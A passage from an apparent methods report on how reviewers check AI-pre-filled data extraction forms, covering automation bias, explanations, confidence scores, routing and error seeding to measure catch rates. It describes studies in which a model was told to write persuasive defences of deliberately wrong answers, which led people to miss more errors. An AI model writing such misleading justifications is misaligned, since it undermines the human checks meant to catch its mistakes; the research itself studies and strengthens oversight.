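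How far the clinical results apply therefore depends on the field being extracted. The diagnostic experiments are reason for caution about fields that need interpretation, such as a trial's risk of bias, although their percentages come from tests with far more wrong suggestions than a good machine would make. A sample size or an event count is more like a drug dose in a consultation note. For values like these, clinical studies offer plenty of data on how much people edit but little on how many errors they miss. Checking greatly improves speech-recognition notes, but it may help less when a wrong number looks reasonable.

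## What the checker is shown beside the suggested value

A checker usually has to compare a plausible number with the article to discover that it is wrong. Review software can make this faster by linking to the right page, showing the relevant text, explaining the value or giving a confidence score. Some of these aids help checkers find more errors, but others lead them to approve more suggested values.

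### What each aid saves and hides

| Shown beside the value | Work it saves | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| The whole article | None | Nothing in the article, though a tired checker may give up before finding it |
| A link to the location | Finding the page | A better source for the value elsewhere in the article |
| Retrieved passages | Opening the article | Column headings, footnotes and anything the search missed |
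| A machine-written explanation | Reading the source and judging it | Evidence against the value |
| A confidence score | Choosing where to look | The reason for doubt, and errors the model is confident about |

In the earlier error, the machine entered the trial's total of 150 patients for a drug group of 100. With only the article, the checker has to find the results table. A link saves her the search, but it may lead to the sentence in the abstract where the machine found "150 patients", and she may approve the value because the number matches. A retrieved passage could mislead her in the same way. An explanation could correctly give the trial's enrollment as 150 patients but omit that the field is for one group. A score of 97% gives her nothing to compare with the article.

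Links and passages should therefore work best against invented values, which have no real source, and less well against values taken from the wrong place, which made up over half of the genuine model errors in the EviStreams analysis.

### The CSIRO experiment

Irons and colleagues, at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, compared three of these aids on something close to a pre-filled form. The 162 participants, members of the public whose catch rates were given earlier, read three articles about threatened animals from *The Conversation*, a website where academics write for general readers. The form had five fields per article: the study's location, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

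A small OpenAI model filled in all 15 fields correctly, so the researchers also asked it for "plausible but incorrect answers". They edited these to match the right answers in format and detail. One wrong answer placed a Scottish study of the capercaillie, a large grouse, in Alberta. On average, 30% of the answers a participant saw were wrong.

Each participant saw the full article, three paragraphs, or an explanation written by the same small model. BM25, a standard search method, picked the paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer and the field name.

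| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Acceptance rate | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Catch rate (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Wrong answers accepted, per 100 answers (calculated) | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Right answers rejected, per 100 answers (calculated) | 6 | 11 | 1 |

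The last three rows are calculated from the published averages, using the earlier formulas for catch rates and false correction rates. They show that the explanation group made up for most of its extra missed errors by rejecting almost no right answers. Overall accuracy hid this difference because it counts both kinds of mistake equally.

Irons and colleagues present each group's accuracy on the wrong answers in a chart, and their statistical tests are consistent with the calculated gaps. The explanation group's accuracy was 1.78 standard deviations below the paragraph group's and 1.18 below the full-article group's. If the calculated gaps of 40 and 33 percentage points are right, individual participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of roughly 23 to 28 points, which is plausible because each person judged only four or five wrong answers.

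Participants didn't seem to notice that they were missing more errors. Average confidence was 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in every group. People with the explanation rated their help as more useful than people with the PDF did, and they reported less work. They also trusted the AI that filled in the form more (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups), although its answers were no better in their group. A team that chooses its software by asking reviewers which display they prefer could easily end up with the one with which they miss the most errors.

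Some details of the design affect how far the 40% applies elsewhere. People in the explanation group could not open the article, so the result applies to explanations that replace the source. The researchers also told them that "a different AI will check the answer", but instructed the model to defend it. A tool that asked a second model for an honest check might do better. On the other hand, the model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead of defending it. The researchers kept those explanations, so some of the errors participants caught may have been ones the explanation pointed out.

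The 81% for the paragraphs is probably too high for real data extraction. The wrong answers were mostly invented, so a search for their words would find little to support them. But a search for "150 patients" would find the misleading sentence in the abstract. News articles are also shorter and easier to read than trial reports, and the participants had no stake in the data. Irons and colleagues expect professional curators to be less inclined to accept a model's explanation, but they did not test any curators.

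### Automating the search or the decision

Irons and colleagues explain the difference between the groups using earlier research that distinguishes automating the search for information from automating the decision. Someone who receives three paragraphs still has to compare them with the answer, while an explanation that ends in a verdict already includes that comparison. In the earlier research, automating the decision made people less engaged with the task, and so less able to notice errors and recover from them.

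Accuracy also depended on the kind of answer. It was similar in all three groups for the location and the technology, which had short answers. For the other fields, which needed a list or a summary, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with the paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance. The explanation group accepted the most of these longer answers, and the paragraph group accepted the fewest. Irons and colleagues suggest that people with an explanation accepted answers that were hard to check because accepting was easier, while people whose paragraphs didn't settle the question preferred to reject. This analysis was exploratory and covered only nine of the longer answers. If the result holds for reviews, a passage may be enough for checking a country or a sample size,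 but a reviewer checking a description of the treatment needs the article.

Search and decision are harder to separate in data extraction than in this experiment. Much of the difficulty is knowing which table, treatment group or time point the form refers to. Software that selects a passage also selects among these, and a checker who reads only that passage cannot correct the selection. Irons and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Butcher and colleagues, in which people worked faster with retrieved passages than with the full text but missed more of the key information.

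### Do explanations help people find errors?

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 80 online workers each judged whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims, based on Wikipedia, to fool readers. One group had no help, and the others saw ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation from ChatGPT, or both. ChatGPT's verdicts, from the long-superseded GPT-3.5, were right for 78% of the claims. The table gives the share of claims people judged correctly.

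| What people saw | When ChatGPT's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were about as accurate with the explanation (74%) as with the passages (73%), and the explanation cut the time per claim from two and a half minutes to one. As in the CSIRO experiment, the average didn't show the harm from wrong explanations, which left people less accurate than they would have been with no help.

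Contrastive explanations, which present arguments for both sides, removed most of this harm. But people then had to choose between two fluent arguments, and their accuracy fell by 14 percentage points on claims where a single explanation would have been right. It rose by 21 points where a single explanation would have been wrong. At those rates, contrastive explanations would improve overall accuracy only if the machine were wrong more than 40% of the time. A review team might still want them for a few important fields, because a missed error does more harm there than a false alarm, but they did no better than the passages.

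People who saw only passages, or arguments for both sides, did not see an overall verdict from ChatGPT, so part of their advantage may have come from judging without a suggested answer. Someone opening a pre-filled form cannot do that. The CSIRO comparison is fairer in this respect because everyone saw the same suggested answers.

Adding the explanation seems to have cancelled some of the passages' benefit, as accuracy on the wrongly explained claims fell from 54% to 43%. With 16 people per group, that could be chance, but a larger experiment also suggests this effect. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 Americans hard trivia questions with answers from a fictional AI, with or without an explanation and links to sources. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the AI.

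| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it for wrong ones, which is what a checker needs, but most of the reduction disappeared when an explanation accompanied them. (People agreed with wrong answers so often because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

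Self-contradictory explanations did help people spot wrong answers. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million. People rejected 30% of the wrong answers that came with a self-contradictory explanation, compared with 17% when the explanation was consistent. In Si and colleagues' experiment, self-contradiction was also the most common reason people overruled a wrong explanation. A better model will presumably write fewer such explanations, so checkers will lose one of their best clues that an answer is wrong.

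Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments on automation bias, with 19,774 participants, and also concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable to its users without helping them notice its errors. In one experiment, 92 radiologists read mammograms with heatmaps of the areas that influenced the AI's assessment. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong. In another, offering several types of explanation did not significantly help people detect wrong advice when screening chemotherapy prescriptions. Romeo and Conti included only studies of automation bias or overreliance, and they acknowledge that their search missed relevant work, so their review can't show how often explanations fail in general.

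The main exception they found is an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and they made the AI's answer easy to check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites Fok and Weld's related argument that explanations seldom let a person verify an AI's answer, and so rarely help the two do better together than either does alone.

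This suggests testing whether an explanation in a pre-filled form gives the checker something to verify. "The standard deviation is 12 because the article reports a standard error of 1.2 for 100 patients, and 1.2 × √100 = 12" gives the checker two numbers to look up and a calculation to redo. "The article clearly reports a standard deviation of 12" only repeats the claim more firmly. In discussing Kim and colleagues' results, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) likewise distinguishes cues that make checking easier from cues that make an answer look more authoritative.

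### Whether people open the source

A link to a source can help people check an answer, but it can also make them trust an answer they haven't checked. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants said that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, and 189 of the 308 never clicked on one. Participants opened a source for about a quarter of the answers that had them. They were right 60% of the time when they did and 49% when they didn't, although the people who click may be more careful anyway.

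Putting the text in the same window seems to help. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 online workers decide whether to use an AI's verdict on eight factual claims or do more research. Two documents sat behind boxes on the same screen, and 64% of workers opened both for every claim. Only three people never opened any. Explanations made people less thorough. Without an explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. People given explanations did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts, perhaps because most people still read at least one document.

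Makers of review software rely heavily on source quotations. Elicit says that each value it extracts is one click away from the quotes, tables or figures behind it, "so verification doesn't offset time savings". When it introduced its systematic review tool, Elicit said that it always adds an explanation to the quotes to make answers easy to check. These claims are about convenience, and neither announcement reports what share of errors users catch. In experiments by Kim and Si, people did worse on wrong answers when shown sources with an explanation than when shown sources alone. In the best evidence from actual data extraction, links that people had placed with the Data Abstraction Assistant did not make verification more accurate.

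Reading the source doesn't guarantee a correct judgement, even for experts. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources, rated whether each source supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%.

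The exceptions are worrying. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, since they had to rate every source.

Reverse causation may explain some of that difference, because a physician whom the AI had already persuaded would be more likely to see support in its sources. Chanda and colleagues told participants to judge support separately from correctness, but they did not randomly assign good and bad citations. Apparent support was also a useful signal overall. Where most raters saw support, the AI was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% where they saw none. But in the 7% of cases where the AI was wrong despite apparent support, physicians' resistance to its answer fell sharply.

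### Confidence scores

A confidence score could direct a checker to the values most likely to be wrong, if it predicts errors. People may follow it even when it doesn't. Warren and colleagues chose claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty, which meant the displayed percentage couldn't help participants tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Participants still used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when its certainty was high and 47% when it was low. They had no way of knowing that the score was uninformative, and following it would be sensible if the system were well calibrated.

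Explaining the AI's uncertainty in words did not significantly change how often people relied on wrong verdicts. Some participants found the explanations contradictory and confusing. One explanation listed reasons for and against a verdict that the AI had reached with 31% certainty.

A single number may also discourage people from checking the details. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues in which 93 people selected job candidates with an AI dashboard. Those who saw one overall matching score examined the underlying information less than those who saw separate scores for education, skills and personality, but their decisions were not measurably worse.

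Before displaying confidence scores, a review team can test them on articles for which it already has independently extracted data. It should test each type of field separately, because an average can hide poor calibration. Suppose the machine gives 95% confidence to 900 sample sizes and 100 standard deviations, and gets 2% of the sample sizes and 32% of the standard deviations wrong. It has made 50 errors in 1,000 values, or 5%, so the score looks perfectly calibrated, but a checker who trusts it will skip the standard deviations, which contain nearly two thirds of the errors.

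## When the suggestion appears and which items a person checks

When software shows a confidence score, the reviewer still decides which values to check. A team can instead decide this in advance by setting its software to show the machine's values later, for fewer fields, or not at all. Most evidence on these designs comes from people reading medical images, matching faces or choosing food. It shows how people react to them, but not how many errors a review team would catch.

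### Answering first

In this design, the reviewer reads the article and saves her own value before the software shows her the machine's. She can then change hers. This should weaken anchoring, because she read the article without a number in mind. Accepting the machine's value also saves her little effort, since she has already done the work.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI's assessment alongside the image, and eight recorded their own answers before seeing it. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw the assessment immediately reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, those who answered first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% versus 62%) and less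 accurate when it was right (94% versus 96%). With so few participants, these differences are uncertain.

Once they had answered, the radiologists revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI, although the AI was right more often (94% compared with 90%). So answering first can lead people to disregard good advice as well as bad. A reviewer can usually settle a conflict by rechecking the article, and the software could require her to do this before she keeps either value.

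*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, describes a study in which nearly 800 people used an AI to assess skin conditions. Both laypeople and physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

Deferring to an AI's suggestion is not always harmful. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI alone scored higher than either group.

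Answering first added little time in these experiments. The radiologists averaged about three minutes per image in either order, and the clinicians took 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI did. However, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* cites several studies in which radiologists read scans faster when they could see the AI's results from the start, often with only slightly worse performance. Answering first would probably add more time in data extraction, because the reviewer has to extract each item instead of just verifying the machine's entry, whereas a radiologist has to examine the image either way.

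Users' opinions also differed. The radiologists who answered first rated the AI less useful, as might be expected since they seldom took its advice. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, at least 95% of clinicians in both groups said they would use the tool in their daily work.

A form that records both answers also lets a team measure how far suggestions move its reviewers. Researchers who study advice use this formula:

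weight of advice = (final answer − first answer)/(suggested answer − first answer)

If a reviewer reads 146 from a bar graph, sees the machine's 142 and settles on 143, the weight she gave the suggestion is 0.75, because she moved three-quarters of the way toward it. The weight is 0 if she ignores the suggestion and 1 if she adopts it. A high weight doesn't prove bias, because moving halfway is reasonable if the two answers are independent and equally reliable.

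In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to make a similar estimate, the percentage of tumour cells in images, and to repeat it two weeks later with an AI's figure in view. The AI's figure influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. About 7% of the time, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct answer. The experts did not see their earlier answers the second time, so the study shows how a suggestion affects a visual estimate more than it shows the effect of answering first.

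People also seem more likely to switch to the AI's answer when they are unsure of their own. In a small exploratory analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the odds of switching fell by about 42% with each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale. Switching when unsure is sensible if people know when they are likely to be wrong.

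### Hidden extraction and comparison

A team can go further and show the reviewer the machine's answers only where they differ from hers. The machine acts as a second extractor and fills in its own copy of the form, which nobody opens, and software compares the two forms. The reviewer or an adjudicator then checks each mismatch against the article. This targets complacency as well as anchoring, because the reviewer never sees a long run of correct answers from the machine.

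Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested a version of this with 86 online participants, who judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition, people saw the AI's answer with the photographs. In another, they answered first, saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs, and could then change their own.

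| Share of all decisions | Verdict shown at once | Verdict shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person's final answer wrong | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| AI wrong, person's final answer also wrong | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| All wrong answers | 7.7% | 6.8% |

The overall difference was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, people did significantly worse with the design that showed its verdict only after a disagreement. In 26% of those cases, the participant had already made the same mistake, so there was no disagreement to prompt a second look. In the rest, people gave up a correct answer 16% of the time. Kokje and colleagues point out that this design does better on the AI's mistakes if the cases with no disagreement are excluded, but excluding them removes the hardest photographs from only one side of the comparison.

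Shared mistakes should be less common in data extraction than in screening, because two misreadings of a table may well produce different numbers, while two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match. Shared mistakes are still likely where the article itself is misleading. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* notes that arbitration corrects an AI's errors in reading eye photographs only when the human readers don't share them.

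Comparing one person's entries with the machine's saves the time of a second human extractor, but someone has to settle the mismatches. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a trial in which an AI replaced the second of two radiologists. The radiologist and AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists did, but 38% more cases went to arbitration.

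An independent check also requires keeping the person's answers out of the machine's input. Everett and colleagues looked at a sample of 58 cases in which an AI was supposed to list diagnoses independently. Its list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the clinician had already entered them, and in 3% when the AI had gone first. A review team that pastes a half-finished form into a chatbot and asks for a second extraction could easily get back its own mistakes.

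### Delays and prompts

Some designs keep the suggestion but make people stop and think before they accept it. These are usually called cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose. They are meant to keep people from clicking out of habit or to save effort.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 online workers. The workers looked at photographs of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and explained its choice. Depending on the design, people waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, had to click a button to see it, or had to answer before seeing it.

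The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, always because it had failed to recognise the ingredient that mattered. People could see that ingredient in the photograph. The table shows how often they identified the right ingredient. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Help | All meals | AI wrong | AI right (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% | 40% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% | 72% |
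| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 67% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than with no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, because they also seem to have rejected more good suggestions. At these rates, forcing would raise overall accuracy only if the machine were wrong on more than about a fifth of items. Rejecting good suggestions should do less harm in data extraction, since a reviewer who doubts a correct value will usually find it in the article. The three designs' results did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show which one to choose.

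People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). Across all the designs, they handled the AI's mistakes best when using the ones they liked and trusted least. People who most enjoy effortful thinking gained the most from forcing, but they were also the ones who liked it less than an ordinary suggestion. A team that introduces such a design should expect complaints, including from its most careful reviewers.

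Later experiments have had mixed results. Kokje and colleagues also let 80 people request the AI's verdict on a pair of faces instead of showing it automatically. Participants asked for it 27% of the time, and their overall accuracy was about the same as when they always saw it. Those who had asked for a verdict tended to follow it, whether it was right or wrong, presumably because they asked when they were unsure. A reviewer with a "show suggestion" button would probably press it when a graph is blurred or a description is vague, which is also when she is easiest to sway.

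Prompts that direct people to the content look more promising than delays. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that people relied less on wrong suggestions when the explanation was incomplete and they had to work out the rest. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed AI-written plans for a writing task, and prompts to examine a plan's assumptions reduced overreliance more than "what if" questions did. For a standard deviation, a comparable prompt might be "Which statistic is this, according to the article?"

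Delays add a lot of time on long forms. A 30-second wait on each of 60 fields in 50 studies adds 25 hours, and the reviewer can spend the wait reading email. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision, which in a review would mean a few important or error-prone fields.

### Blank fields and marked passages

Selective pre-filling leaves the most important fields empty. Before extraction starts, the team lists the fields that could change the review's conclusions, such as event counts, group sizes and standard deviations, and the machine fills in the rest. Reviewers have no suggested value to accept in the blank fields, so this design prevents passive acceptance there, whatever the cause, but it does not protect the pre-filled fields.

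The evidence for leaving fields blank is indirect. In the meal experiment, people without AI did far better than people with it on the items that the AI got wrong, and far worse on the others. A team doesn't know in advance which values will be wrong, so leaving a field blank makes sense where reviewers are accurate on their own or where a missed error would do serious harm. It makes less sense for a field that the machine extracts better than reviewers do, unless someone later compares the reviewer's answer with a hidden machine value.

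When a form leaves only some fields blank, the values in neighbouring fields can still mislead the reviewer. If the form leaves the number of events blank but shows a group size of 150, a reviewer may take the event count from the column for the whole trial. It is safer to leave blank all the numbers that go into one effect estimate, although each blank field takes as long to fill as it would in manual extraction.

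When the form shows a value, the software can require the checker to highlight the supporting passage before approving the value. This makes it harder to accept a value without opening the article, and it leaves a record that a colleague can audit. No published experiment seems to have tested this requirement. The links in the Data Abstraction Assistant trial did not improve the check, but the first extractor placed them, not the checker.

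The emissions experiment suggests that the requirement should apply equally to accepted and corrected values, because people missed more errors when only rejections required extra work. The checker should mark the column heading and the name of the statistic as well as the number. Otherwise, she could approve the 150 by highlighting "150 patients" in the abstract. For "not reported", she has no passage to mark, but she can list the sections and supplements she searched.

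### Showing people only the doubtful items

Routing lets software decide which values a person sees. It aims to save time, and it may also help with the rarity of errors, since a reviewer who sees only doubtful values meets more wrong ones. Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues, in *Automated Quality Assurance for LLM-Assisted Evidence Extraction in Systematic Reviews*, presented such a system at ISPOR Europe 2026, a health economics conference. For each value that a language model extracts, the system chooses one of three actions:

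- If the model's confidence is high enough for that type of field, the software accepts the value without human review.
- If the confidence is lower, a person verifies the value.
- If the value is probably wrong, the software hides it, and a person fills in the field from the article.

In a test on 272 fields, the system accepted 116, sent 154 for verification and hid 2. Overall accuracy was 98.2%, with 75.2% less effort than manual extraction. Of the accepted values, 95.7% were right, which leaves about five errors that go into the finished data without anyone seeing them.

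Nowak and colleagues did not test human reviewers. They replayed completed extraction tasks and assumed that people would correct every error they were shown, so the five confident errors account for the entire shortfall from 100%. Their effort figures imply that the model got about 33 fields wrong, 27 of them among those sent for verification. If a real checker caught 60% of the 27, about 11 would remain along with the five confident errors, and accuracy would be about 94%. If the same person checked every field and caught errors at the same rate, about 13 would remain. To match that with routing, the person would have to catch about 70% of the errors in the doubtful fields. The catch rate could rise that much because 18% of the values the person sees would be wrong instead of 12%, but nobody has measured whether it does.

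Most of the saving also comes from the assumption in the test that verifying a correct value takes a quarter of the work of entering it manually. Under that assumption, checking every field already saves about 63% of the effort, and routing raises the saving to 75%.

A team that uses routing should also send the checker a random sample of the confident values, without labelling them as confident. Otherwise the team cannot tell if the machine's confidence stops matching its accuracy, for example after a model update. The team could also have a person check every critical value, because a wrong treatment effect and a wrong country count equally against a 95% accuracy target.

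Another option is to have people check the items on which independent answers disagree. Agarwal, Visokay and colleagues (2026), in *CARF*, did this when screening records for a review of how researchers establish causes of death. Three experts divided 5,263 records between them, so only one person judged each. A DeepSeek model then judged every record from the title and abstract, without access to the experts' decisions. It disagreed with the expert on 2,104 records (40%), sometimes only about the reason for exclusion, and those records went back to the experts.

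The model's disagreements flagged 11 of the 14 labelling errors the team had already identified. Flagging 40% of records at random would have caught five or six. But with only 14 known errors, the true share caught could be anywhere from about half to 95%. Rereading the flagged records takes 60% less work than having a second person screen everything, but it misses errors shared by the expert and the model, like the other three, because nobody rereads the records on which they agree.

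How the team presents a disagreement can also affect the decision. At a later stage of Agarwal and colleagues' study, one expert reviewed 1,346 disagreements with the model's reasoning in view, and 114 decisions changed. Some of these changes probably corrected real errors, but others may have been on borderline records where a fluent argument persuaded the expert. An adjudicator who saw only the abstract and two unlabelled votes would be harder to persuade. However, the study used the disagreements mainly to train a smaller model, which required the expert to read the reasoning.

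### A time budget for 50 studies

Suppose a review has 50 studies and a form with 60 fields, ten of them critical, so there are 3,000 values in all. The following figures are assumptions chosen for illustration:

- Extracting a value from the article takes 2 minutes, and verifying a pre-filled one takes 30 seconds. This is the same ratio that Nowak and colleagues assumed.
- Correcting a value or settling a mismatch takes another 2 minutes.
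- The machine and a person working alone each get 5% of fields wrong, and their mistakes are independent.
- A checker catches 60% of the machine's errors and spoils no correct values. People settle every mismatch correctly.

"Independent extraction" here means that a person fills in the field and the machine is the hidden second extractor.

| Procedure | Hours | Errors left in critical fields | Errors left in other fields |
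|---|---|---|---|
| Verify all 60 fields | 28 | 10 | 50 |
| Extract 10 independently, verify 50 | 42 | about 1 | 50 |
| Extract 10 independently, accept 50 unchecked | 18 | about 1 | 125 |
| Extract all 60 independently | 110 | about 1 | about 6 |

Extracting the ten critical fields independently and verifying the rest takes about 14 hours more than verifying everything, and prevents about nine errors in the critical fields. A team that can't spare those hours could stop verifying the other fields. Compared with verifying everything, it would finish ten hours sooner and still prevent those nine errors, but it would leave 75 more errors in the other fields. Such errors may be acceptable in the funding source, but hardly in the patients' ages if the review compares age groups.

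The result depends heavily on the catch rate. If checkers caught 90% of errors, verification would leave two or three in the critical fields, and the extra hours would prevent about one error. The result also depends on how long verification takes. The 28 hours allow 34 minutes per study, whereas reviewers working from Claude's drafts in Gartlehner and colleagues' trial took a median of 84 minutes. If verifying a value takes a minute, the extra time for independent extraction falls to about 10 hours, because the team no longer has to verify those ten fields.

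The benefit would be smaller if the person and the machine made the same mistakes. If they made the same error in 1% of the critical fields, the comparison would miss five errors instead of one. A team can limit this by giving the reviewer a precise definition of each critical field, such as "patients analysed in this group at 12 weeks", so that she is less likely to pick the same misleading number as the machine.

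## Seeding known errors to measure the catch rate

The benefit of independent extraction depends on what share of the machine's errors a team's checkers catch. The team can measure this catch rate by planting known mistakes among the machine's values and counting how many the checkers find. Software engineers proposed this method, called error seeding, in the early 1970s, and many airports now use a version of it every day.

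### Planting, scoring and removing the errors

A colleague who won't check any of the forms runs the audit:

1. She decides which types of error to plant and how serious each would be if it survived. Mistakes that the machine made in a pilot or an earlier review are the best models, for example a standard error of 1.2 entered as a standard deviation, or a trial's total of 150 patients entered for one group.
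2. She picks fields at random for each type and extracts them from the articles herself, to be sure that the machine's values were right.
3. She puts in the wrong values. To plant a missing item, she replaces a right value with "not reported" or deletes the whole row.
4. She records each field, its right value, the planted value, the type and the severity in a sealed list that the checkers cannot open.
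5. The checkers work as usual, with their normal software and deadlines.
6. After they sign off the forms, she scores each planted error. It counts as caught if the checker changed or flagged it. She notes separately whether the new value was right.
7. She restores the right value in every seeded field. Someone else confirms that the number restored equals the number planted, and only then does the analysis begin.

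If the software shows a supporting passage beside each value, the planted values need passages too, or the gap will give them away.

### Estimating how many errors remain

Suppose the forms contain 3,000 values and the colleague plants 60 errors. The checker catches 45, a catch rate of 75%. The 95% confidence interval is about 63% to 84% by Wilson's method, which suits small samples. The checker also finds 90 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, those 90 are 75% of the total, so about 120 existed and 30 remain. Across the confidence interval, the number remaining ranges from about 17 to 53. The true uncertainty is a little wider, because chance also affects how many real errors she finds.

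The 90 must be confirmed errors, not just changed fields. If 20 of the changes replaced correct values with wrong ones, she found only 70 real errors. The estimated total is then about 93, so about 23 remain. With the 20 she introduced, the form contains about 43 wrong entries instead of 30. Someone therefore has to check every changed value against the article, which also gives the team its false correction rate.

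The team should report missing items separately from wrong values. The same 45 catches could look like this:

| | Planted | Caught | Catch rate | Real errors found | Estimated to remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong values | 40 | 36 | 90% | 72 | 8 |
| Missing items | 20 | 9 | 45% | 18 | 22 |
| Both | 60 | 45 | 75% | 90 | 30 |

Most of the remaining errors are missing items, which the overall rate of 75% doesn't show. The bottom row gives the right total only because the planted errors have the same mix as the real ones, two wrong values for each missing item. If the machine had entered 40 wrong values and missed 80 items, the checker would have found 36 of each. Applying the overall rate to those 72 errors would give an estimate of 24 remaining, when the true number is 48.

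The calculation comes from wildlife biology. To count the fish in a lake, biologists release some tagged fish and see what share of the next catch has tags. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), written at the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, gives the formula as

total errors = (errors found × errors planted)/planted errors found

where the total and the errors found both include the planted ones. In the example, 135 × 60/45 = 180, and subtracting the 60 planted errors leaves 120.

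The estimate is unstable when the numbers are small. In one of the 1977 examples, a program contains 80 original errors and 20 planted ones, and a programmer finds 25 in all. If five of the 25 are planted, the formula gives the correct total of 100. If six are planted, it gives 83, and if four are, 125. With 60 planted errors and 45 caught, catching one more or one fewer changes the estimate of 120 by only about three. The 1977 work also includes a version that adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. This version changes the estimate little in the example, but it still gives an answer when the checker catches none of the planted errors.

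### When planted errors are easier to find

The estimate depends on real and planted errors being equally hard to find. If the checker catches 75% of the planted errors but only 60% of the real ones, the 90 real errors she found came from a total of 150, so 60 remain, twice the estimate of 30. If the planted errors are harder to find than the real ones, the estimate understates her catch rate and overstates the number of errors left.

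People who invent errors will probably make them too easy to catch. They are likely to think of swapped digits and impossible ages before a result from the wrong follow-up visit. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* deals with unequal difficulty by sorting errors into categories and making a separate estimate for each category, as in the table above. This helps only if the team can tell which category an error belongs to, and if the errors within a category are about equally hard to catch.

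A team can test the assumption that the checker misses real and planted errors at the same rate by having two people independently extract a sample of the checked articles from scratch. Their extractions will show which of the machine's errors she missed. The sample will contain few real errors, so the test will detect only a large difference between the two rates.

### How many errors to plant

To distinguish a 60% catch rate from an 80% one, a team needs about 80 planted errors in each group it compares, such as forms with and without explanations. That gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing a single group against a fixed standard of 60% takes about 42 planted errors. Both figures are for one type of error, so measuring wrong values and missing items separately with the same precision takes twice as many.

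They also assume that each catch is independent, which fails if the colleague puts ten errors into one article. A checker who never opens that article will miss nearly all ten, but those misses reflect only one lapse of attention. Putting one or two errors in each article is safer.

Few reviews have room for 160 planted errors, but a team could plant 20 in each of eight reviews and combine the results, as long as the software and the people stay much the same.

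### Faults in software

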